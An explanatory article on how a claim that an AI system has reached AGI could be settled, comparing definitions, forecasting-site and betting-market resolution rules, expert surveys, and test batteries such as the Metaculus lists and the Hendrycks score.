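# Rules for Declaring That an AI System Has Reached AGI: Waiting Periods, Expert Agreement and Outside Testing

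## What a rule for declaring AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they wanted a name for the field's older, larger goal. For a long time nobody needed to know exactly what counted as AGI, but now people forecast and bet on when it will arrive, and two large companies once wrote it into a contract, so someone has to be able to decide that it has arrived.

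A declaration rule is a procedure for deciding whether an AI system has reached AGI. Some people would take the developer's word. Others want a list of tests drawn up in advance, questioning by outsiders, or agreement among experts after a waiting period. A few think nobody should declare AGI at all.

### The charter definition

The most often quoted definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the charter to April 2018 and finds the same wording in every version since at least March 2019.

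Suppose two people bet in January on whether AGI, in the charter's sense, will exist by the end of the year. In December, one points to a new model with startling test scores, and the other replies that the model still can't run a building site. They can't use the charter to settle the bet, because it names no test, no judge and no date by which anyone must decide.

The individual words are also ambiguous. "Most" could mean more than half of occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and a system that beats people at 60% of tasks might cover only 40% of wages. "Humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. "Economically valuable" is even harder to pin down because the value of work changes. Once machines can do some kind of work cheaply, its price falls, and a measure based on wages then gives more weight to the work machines still can't do. A bettor who insists on that measure could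 refuse to pay for a very long time without being clearly wrong.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such gaps hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine the result a definition gives. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several types of definition. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on a psychometric profile, the efficiency of learning new skills or a ladder of capability levels. It could not be judged under economic definitions, like the charter's, because no one had supplied evidence of machines replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve little weight today, but the variation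 in results from the same evidence is harder to dismiss.

OpenAI did not apply its own definition when it launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he specified no definition, test or threshold of evidence.

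### Five parts of a rule

Anything that could settle the January bet has to fill in five blanks.

1. Which system counts. This may be the model alone, or the model inside its harness (the software that manages its memory, tools and inputs during a test). The rule also has to say whether several specialised programs can count together, and whether a system that only the developer's staff can use is eligible.
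2. The standard: which tasks, which people to compare with, by what margin, and at what cost.
3. The evidence. A developer's own results, an examination by outsiders and six months of public use are very different things to rely on.
4. The judge, who may be the developer, a platform's administrator, a court or a panel.
5. The timetable, meaning when the judge starts, when the judge must finish, and which date goes on the record.

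Forecasting platforms have had to write such rules because their users lose points when a question resolves badly. They call the written conditions that settle a question resolution criteria. An early example is *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, where thousands of people post and update predictions. To qualify, a single unified software system had to pass four tests. The evidence could be a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers. If anyone disputed the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author would vote. The recorded date would be the date the system was first publicly described.

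That is far more than the charter offers, but it sets no deadline for the three voters. It also shows how one part of a rule can weaken another. However hard the tests are, a credible statement from the developer is enough to pass them if nobody objects.

### Three dates for one system

The question "When did AGI arrive?" can have more than one answer. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 14 March 2031. The model already meets the agreed standard for AGI, but the company's staff don't know it yet. The company tests the model through the summer and announces it on 2 September 2031. Outside experts then examine it, argue, and vote on 20 June 2032 that it is AGI.

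Suppose a capable system first exists in March 2031, the public first hears of it in September, and the judges accept it the following June. Any of these dates could reasonably count as the date AGI was reached. A bet on "AGI before July 2031" wins only if the rule uses the date the system first existed. A bet on "AGI before 2032" also wins if the rule uses the announcement date, but loses if it uses the acceptance date. The loser could change the result by asking the judges to backdate their decision, which means accepting the claim in 2032 but recording the earlier date on which the system first met the standard.

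Most people probably have the existence date in mind, and it is the hardest to establish. Outsiders examined only a version later than the March model, perhaps with a better harness, so they need the developer's records to work out what the March model could do. If that model fell short until engineers gave it a new memory tool in August, the existence date depends on whether the rule counts the harness as part of the system. The announcement date is easy to verify, but the company chooses it. The acceptance date is the best documented but the least informative about the technology, since a slow panel can delay it by a year.

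The delay before an announcement may also grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected developers or governments to keep advanced systems for internal use, out of public view. This is the opinion of a small group, and it concerns systems for coding and AI research in particular. If they are right, though, a rule that counts only commercial products could recognise AGI long after it was reached, even if the rule worked as its drafters intended.

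### Declaring too early and declaring too late

A rule can lead to a declaration too early, before a system meets the standard for AGI, or too late, after a system has already met it. Both errors depend on what the standard is, so people with different standards can disagree about whether the same announcement is premature or overdue, and testing cannot resolve their disagreement.

Even with a fixed standard, the judge will rarely be certain. Let *p* be the judge's probability that the system qualifies, *E* the cost of declaring too early and *L* the cost of holding back when the system does qualify. Declaring now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pL*. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

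*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If a false declaration would do nine times as much damage as a missed one, the judge should wait for 90% confidence. If a missed declaration would do nine times as much damage as a false one, 10% is enough. An irreversible transfer of money looks like the first case, while extra security measures around a possibly dangerous model look more like the second, because the owner can remove them if the alarm proves false. The same evidence can therefore justify the security measures but not the transfer. This is the reasoning behind a provisional declaration, a first finding that triggers limited, reversible measures while the final decision is still open.

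Governments face the same choice whenever a policy refers to AGI, and Mitchell warned in Scientific American that varying definitions could change how such policies apply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past successive capability thresholds. Such a threshold binds a company only if someone outside the company can establish that the company has reached it.

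### What the rule does to a forecast

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the speed of progress and partly because they are often answering different questions under different rules.

Metaculus runs two forecasting questions that set the date of AGI as the day a system meeting a fixed list of requirements is announced. One question is about "weakly general" AI, and the other, which has a stricter list, is about the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of specialists when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives answers from the experts and from a group of superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a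 techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, includes figures from the latest AI Impacts survey.

| Forecast | Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,800 forecasters, October 2026 | Announcement of a system that meets a fixed list | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | Announcement of a system that meets a stricter list | November 2030 |
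| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, every task (from Portfolio) | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation (from Portfolio) | AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation becomes automatable | 2098 |

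The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that majority agreement happens before 2100. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, half of 80%. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, assuming a straight line between the panel's 2050 median and its 75% point in 2065. This estimate is rough, since the medians may come from different people, but it widens the gap between the experts and Metaculus.

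Timing accounts for some of that gap. On 20 June the Metaculus medians were June 2028 and February 2033, and by 26 October they had moved earlier, to the dates in the table. The forecast for the first general AI system moved by more than two years in about four months, on the same question. GPT-6 Astra came out in that period, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether it caused the shift. The expert panel answered in April and May, so the June medians are a fairer comparison. They still leave a gap of 17 years between the forecast on Metaculus' stricter question and the experts' forecast.

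The October page also shows a range beside Metaculus's median for weakly general AI, and it begins on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. Some of the past dates may come from old predictions that forecasters never updated. But a past date is also a sensible forecast under a rule that dates AGI by the system's announcement, because a later check could show that a system already on the market qualified. Under a rule that uses the day a panel agrees, the date could not be in the past unless the panel had already agreed.

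We can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the rule, because nobody has put both rules to the same people. The respondents were volunteers on a public site for one rule and an invited panel for the other. The conditions also differ, since the panel's AGI must be commercially available and within a cost limit. The delay between announcement and acceptance probably explains little of the gap, unless the experts expect their colleagues to withhold agreement for a decade. A stricter standard and disagreement about progress are more likely sources.

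The AI Impacts survey comes closer to an experiment, because AI Impacts asked one pool of researchers about two milestones in the same round. It defines the first as AI that can accomplish every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The median forecast dates are 56 years apart. The gap was 69 years in the previous round, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. They attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they say full automation requires in addition to capability. The survey's wording doesn't support that reading, because the question is about what machines *could be built* to do. An occupation is more or less a bundle of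 tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together.

Much of the 56-year gap may therefore reflect how people respond to a phrase, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, but neither problem easily explains a gap within one survey. Sarma and colleagues add that a change of framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even under a single definition, and that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data. With a common rule, forecasters would no longer be disagreeing about wording. They would still disagree about the technology, but it would be possible to check later which of them was right.

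## The view that the developer's announcement is enough

The two people in the January bet could have avoided their argument by agreeing to settle it on whether OpenAI announced by 31 December that it had built AGI. An announcement is public and dated, and anyone can check it in minutes. The bettors wouldn't have to agree on what "most economically valuable work" means, and a bookmaker taking the bet wouldn't have to define intelligence.

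The developer is also well placed to judge. Its staff have usually worked with the system for months before anyone else sees it, and they know about failures that never appear in a launch video. A false claim could embarrass them as soon as customers try the product. This argument is weaker when a company keeps its system in-house, because customers can't catch the mistake. Bookmakers don't need the argument, though, because they only need a fact that both sides of a bet will accept.

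Metaculus forecasters spent a year answering a question of this kind, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (RyanBeck, 2024). In October 2025, 355 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and by late November the estimate was 1%. That month the chief executive of Databricks, a data software company, said that AGI was already here, according to a Business Insider headline that Metaculus listed beside its forecasts. The estimate still stood at 1%, presumably because Databricks isn't a major AI lab, and because saying that AGI exists is different from saying that your company has developed it. A second version of the question, in a Metaculus forecasting tournament, resolved No without anyone needing to test a model.

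### What counts as an announcement

Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and its main rival Polymarket sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 15 cents implies a chance of about 15%. Both platforms have sold contracts on AGI announcements, and differences in wording could decide who gets paid. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, reproduces the rules for two Kalshi contracts in *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. ClearMarket, a site that grades how clearly betting contracts are written, gives Polymarket's rules in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026).

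| Contract | Who has to speak | What the speaker has to announce | Where the platform checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | A listed company, or a private one that at least two major business outlets cover | That it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | The company, US securities filings and 19 news organisations |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | That it has attained AGI | OpenAI |
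| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative | That it has created AGI | OpenAI or its representative, and a consensus of credible reporting |

Kalshi drafted the "any company" contract most carefully. Talk of "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" systems doesn't count unless the company also states outright that it has achieved AGI. That removes most arguments about marketing language, but it makes the payout depend on small choices of words. A company that announces "an AGI-level model" wouldn't trigger the payout unless it also said "we have achieved AGI" about the same model. The list of four verbs doesn't include "built", although Kalshi would presumably accept "we have built AGI".

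The definition of a company may contain a larger loophole. A private firm qualifies only if at least two of the business outlets named in the rules cover its finances or corporate profile, which excludes a company registered just to announce AGI. But this condition seems to apply only to private firms. On a literal reading, a tiny publicly traded company with no AI research could trigger the payout with a press release, because the rules don't require the claim to be true or even plausible.

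It is also unclear when an executive speaks for a company. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI" on a podcast. According to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, the interviewer had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that the definition didn't require the company to last, and put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. His remark would probably fail Kalshi's "any company" test, because a podcast isn't obviously an official announcement and "we" may have meant the whole industry. If Polymarket had offered a contract on Nvidia with the same wording as its OpenAI contract, Huang would surely have counted as an official representative, but traders would still have argued about what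 he meant by "we" and "I think".

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, used even looser wording. Its question *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* counted a claim by the company or by a top executive such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman. Under wording like that, a personal opinion might be enough. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) quotes an example, which Brockman gave reporters in September 2026.

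### Who settles a dispute

Metaculus's administrators resolve its questions, and a forecaster on the wrong side loses points rather than money. Kalshi's own markets team decides whether an event meets a contract's terms. Traders can file a request to settle, but DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes this as a suggestion the team can ignore. In a dispute, a committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding ruling, and traders have no independent body to appeal to.

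Kalshi may also settle a market at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to determine. If OpenAI published a statement too ambiguous to classify and the contract last traded at 60 cents, holders of "Yes" would get 60 cents and holders of "No" 40 cents. A November 2024 amendment to Kalshi's rulebook describes a broader power to work out a "fair payout allocation" when the exchange can't determine the result. Kalshi therefore both writes the question and decides the outcome, and in its terms for another AI contract it reserves the right to start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion".

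Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, a system in which someone from an approved list proposes an outcome, others can dispute it, and holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote on disputes. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, an essay on the blog of the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes a case in which traders had bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He came to a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit, and the market first resolved Yes. Token holders disputed the result, and it flipped to No. His outfit was as public, dated and easy to check as any press release, but the traders still had to agree on what counted as a suit.

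ClearMarket gives Polymarket's AGI contract a C for clarity because the contract relies on several sources and has no rule for choosing between them. The same problem arose over Venezuela's presidential election, as a16z crypto recounts. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so "official information" conflicted with credible reporting. A conflict over AGI would probably be milder, since OpenAI is a better authority on its own statements than Maduro's government was on the vote. A more likely problem is that newspapers report "OpenAI declares AGI" based on an executive's passing remark, while the company's website carries no such statement.

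Relying on an announcement can also cause trouble over dates. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* reports that Hunter Guo bought contracts that would pay if Strategy, a company that accumulates bitcoin, sold any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June Strategy disclosed that it had sold some the week before. Polymarket then published a note saying that the disclosure had come too late, and Guo lost $35,000. In effect, Polymarket settled the bet by the date of the announcement rather than the date of the sale.

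Polymarket's AGI contract contains a similar ambiguity. It pays if OpenAI announces "that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by December 31, 2026". If the company announced on 5 January 2027 that it had created AGI in November 2026, holders of "Yes" could argue that the deadline applies to the creation of AGI, not the announcement. The contract's title weakens that argument because it refers to an announcement before 2027.

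### What the prices show

Before the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave similar odds that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. Around the end of 2025, The Information found odds of 11% to 15% on the two platforms. Kalshi's price was 15% on 3 April 2026. Polymarket's was 14% on 18 May, according to the tracking site Orrery (2026), and 12% on 3 June. These prices don't suggest that traders cared about the difference in wording between the two contracts.

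There was little trading, however. Polymarket's contract had a total volume of about $78,000 by 3 June, and Orrery's page records $10 of trades in 24 hours. By comparison, The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model. With so little trading, a price can stay the same long after opinion has changed, so even a clear gap between the two platforms' prices would be hard to interpret.

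Opening the question to all companies seems to matter more. On 3 April, Kalshi's traders put the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030 at 44%. On 8 June, they put the chance of an announcement by any company before 2030 at 71%. Opinion may have shifted between those dates, but the figures should differ somewhat anyway, because a clear announcement by OpenAI would trigger both contracts, while one by Google or a small listed firm would trigger only the broader one.

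Two Manifold markets allow a rough comparison of looser and stricter wording for the same company and deadline. In early 2025 a trader bet at 25% in Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?*, which counted certain hints as well as a claim. In the market that required a claim, a bet of 500 units of play money moved the price from 23% to 15%. The looser wording had the higher price, as expected, but this is weak evidence because a single small bet could move the stricter market by eight points.

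The prices also differ from forecasts of AGI under stricter rules. On 8 June, Kalshi's traders gave a 73% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2031. On 20 June, the median date on Metaculus for a system that meets its stricter list of criteria was February 2033, which puts the chance of such a system before 2031 below 50%. The two groups of forecasters are different, but if both are right, a company will probably announce AGI before any system meets the stricter list.

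The "any company" price rises by seven points for 2029, from 64% to 71%, but by only two for 2030. This would be a strange forecast of technical progress, because it implies that the chance of a breakthrough drops sharply just as the technology matures. It makes more sense as a forecast of what companies will say, if traders think that companies that haven't claimed AGI by 2030 will have decided to avoid the word. The pattern could also be due to thin trading.

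### Announcing AGI and having it

The titles of both Kalshi contracts are about *achieving* AGI, but the contracts pay for an announcement. Let *q* be the chance that AGI exists by the deadline, *s* the chance that some company announces it if it does exist, and *f* the chance that some company announces it if it doesn't. A fair price for the contract is then

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI by the deadline. One trader thinks AGI is 80% likely by then, and puts the chance of an announcement at 75% if AGI exists and 20% if it doesn't. She should pay 64 cents (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64). Another trader thinks AGI is only 20% likely but expects companies to exaggerate, so he puts those chances at 80% and 60%. He should also pay 64 cents. If a company then announces AGI, both traders collect $1 but still disagree about whether AGI exists. By Bayes'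 rule, she should be about 94% confident that it does, and he should be 25% confident.

Both *s* and *f* depend on what a company gains or loses by speaking. A claim can attract customers and investors, as TechSpot suggested in its headline about a second declaration by Huang in September 2026: *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. A claim can also attract regulators' attention or change what one company owes another, as it could under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft until April 2026. If such terms change, the right price for the contract can shift suddenly even though the technology is the same.

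The people who write the announcement also know the outcome before anyone else. Kalshi's "any company" contract bars trading by anyone with material non-public information and by employees of the sources Kalshi uses to check the outcome. Those sources include "company", so the ban appears to cover the announcing firm's whole staff. The Information reported that firms were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to place bets.

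A company that builds AGI and says nothing never triggers the rule. On Manifold, one trader defended relying on announcements because a market needs something publicly observable, but conceded that this leaves out any system a company keeps quiet about. Other traders tried to get around this with Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, a market on whether a leading lab had privately thought, before October 2023, that it already had AGI. That market still depended on somebody revealing the secret before the deadline, and on what the lab believed rather than what it had built. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* (2025) relies on a government's declaration instead. A government might announce what a company had kept secret, but it has its own reasons to boast or stay silent.

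Defenders of these contracts can reply that an announcement is worth forecasting whether or not the claim is true, because it could move share prices and prompt new laws, and anyone who has to prepare for those effects can use the odds. This seems right, provided that the question is openly about an announcement, as it is in Polymarket's title but not in Kalshi's. The Information presented the odds of an OpenAI announcement as a possible clue to the timing of AGI itself. To use them that way, a reader needs separate estimates of how likely companies are to claim AGI when they have it and when they don't.

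## The view that a list of tests fixed in advance should decide

With a list of tests, the two people in the January bet wouldn't have to guess what a company will choose to say. They could agree on the tests in January and look up the results in December. Neither could choose tests that favour their side, because in January they don't know which tests the next model will pass, and they can't change the list once they find out.

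The best argument for fixing a list of tests in advance is that it keeps people from changing the criteria after they see the results. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the term AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", because people revise the criteria whenever a specialised system masters something that once seemed to need a human mind. People can also loosen the criteria. After a model does brilliantly at mathematics, its admirers may decide that mathematics was what mattered all along. A list can also be shared by people with different ideas of AGI, as long as each side thinks it comes close enough to what they mean.

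### The two Metaculus lists

The best-known lists come from two Metaculus questions, one on "weakly general" AI (question 3479) and one on the first general AI system (question 5121). Both opened in 2020, and each requires a single system to pass all four of its tests. The table gives the first list in Metaculus's original wording and the second from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, where traders use play money.

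| Question | Test | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Systems that can only handle questions in a set format |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Systems that handle grammar but lack common sense |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | Systems that have memorised the exam |
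| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Systems that can't learn something new, or need years of practice |
| First general | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Chatbots that get by on short or evasive answers |
| First general | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | Systems that can't act in the physical world |
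| First general | Average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam across many fields (MMLU), with at least 75% in each | Specialists with large gaps in their knowledge |
| First general | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting one answer per problem | Systems that succeed only if someone picks the best of many attempts |

The last column is mostly inference, because the authors explained only a few of their conditions. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", you have to know something about packing to see that "it" means the trophy.

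The stated purpose of requiring a single unified system was to exclude a set of specialist programs combined just to pass the tests. The system should therefore be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This condition is weaker than it looks, because an engineer could train one language model further on SAT-style problems, Winograd schemas and recorded games. The same network would then do all three, with no separate game-playing part, and it might be no better than before at anything else.

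The two lists also compare the machine with different people. A typical college-educated person should find every test on the first list easy. Each test on the second list only has to be possible for at least some people, presumably different people for different tests, since hardly anyone would average 90% across academic subjects from law to medicine.

A developer's word can settle either question, but only if the developer states that the system meets the criteria, not just that it is AGI. The author and two experts vote on the first question only after a dispute, but they can settle the second without one. They could therefore accept a system that hasn't given a complete demonstration, so the amount of judgement involved can vary even though the tests are fixed.

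### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it and answer questions about it without making anything up.
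2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or a conversation with a non-expert.
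7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a symbolic form suitable for verification.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that this would be strong evidence of the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

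The mix of tasks makes the eight-out-of-ten threshold harder to meet than it sounds. By the pair's count, four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. A system that did the first six would still need two of the last four. Even if it could convert the proofs, it would also have to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or make a major discovery. One reader commented under the bet that these three tasks verge on superintelligence and go substantially beyond what AGI would need.

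The terms allow some tailoring of a system to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The suggested limit per task is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. A panel chosen by mutual agreement will decide. It will have broad discretion and can take months to deliberate if necessary.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

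### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on cognitive tests. They divide intelligence into ten domains, each worth 10 points, and adapt human tests for use on machines, counting a system as AGI if it scores 100%.

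| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds, adapting to unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
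| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
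| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and can rephrase questions to catch a model that trained on the originals. This should help the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different totals, so anyone betting on the result would have to name the grader in advance.

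Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for its long-established tests and clear comparison group, but finds that it doesn't specify whether a system passes if it performs a task only when someone prompts it. The top score may also be stricter than the definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as mastery of every dimension they test, and many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of that.

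Adding up the domains causes a problem that the authors themselves point out. A system could score 90% overall and zero on long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, each out of 100. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weak domains count for more, and at *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. Fourati then averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% (one point above the total in the table) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

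Some of the intermediate figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any of its inputs is zero, but Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula usable. A different tiny number would give a different percentage.

The choice of average matters a great deal for reporting progress but much less for declaring AGI. At a threshold of 100%, a system needs full marks in every domain, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A slightly lower threshold lets strength make up for only a little weakness. Manifold's question *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires more than 95%, so a system must score above half marks in every domain.

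### How the combination rule drives the date

Suppose that each test on a list has a 70% chance of being met by the end of 2030, and that the results are independent. The chance of meeting all four tests on a four-item list is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance of meeting at least *k* out of *n* is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.7*ʲ* × 0.3*ⁿ⁻ʲ*, for *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tests from *n*. For eight out of ten this comes to 38%, and for all ten it is 3%. Two forecasters with identical views about every test could therefore publish very different forecasts of AGI.

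The choice of rule affects the dates just as much. For an even chance of meeting the rule, the chance of passing each test has to be about 74% under the eight-of-ten rule, 84% under all-of-four and 93% under all-of-ten. If the chance of passing each test rises by four percentage points a year after 2030, the median date is around the end of 2031 for eight-of-ten, the middle of 2034 for all-of-four and late 2036 for all-of-ten.

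These figures change if the tests tend to be met together. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each test is 95% likely to be met under fast progress and 45% likely under slow progress. The average for each test is still 70%, but the forecasts move closer together. If the tests were always met or missed together, the combination rule wouldn't matter.

| Rule | Independent tests | Fast or slow progress | Tests that stand or fall together |
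|---|---|---|---|
| All four of four | 24% | 43% | 70% |
| Eight of ten | 38% | 51% | 70% |
| All ten of ten | 3% | 30% | 70% |

Positive correlation between test results always raises a system's chance of qualifying when it must pass every test, but can lower that chance when a few failures are allowed. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests and must pass at least eight, its chance of qualifying is 93% when the results are independent and 90% when it either passes every test or fails every test.

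There is good reason to expect some correlation between results on different tests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities rise with the amount of computing used in training. But not all capabilities rise together, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage. A forecaster might reasonably treat the exam and the programming test on Metaculus's stricter list as nearly one test, and the model car as a separate one.

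A low threshold makes such outliers harmless. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet that two forecasters would lose if at least two achievements on a list happened by the end of 2025. The list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes. Two successes in mathematics or coding would have been enough for the forecasters to lose, even if no robot could do the dishes.

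### How lists age

A model that gets full marks on a battery that includes calculus should manage the school mathematics in the SAT test, but the original wording also requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT papers. Developers train on text from across the internet and have no commercial reason to remove old exams to meet a forecasting site's condition, so a system could outscore nearly every student and still fail on this technicality.

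*Montezuma's Revenge* has the opposite problem, because a lab gains little from having its main model spend up to 100 hours on an old video game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI had met the weakly general question in spirit by 2020, and that the question stayed open because of this item. That year DeepMind announced that its game-playing program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on all 57 of the usual Atari games. But Agent57 couldn't have sat the maths exam, so it didn't meet the requirement for a unified system. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet "No" because of the combination of the game and the unified requirement.

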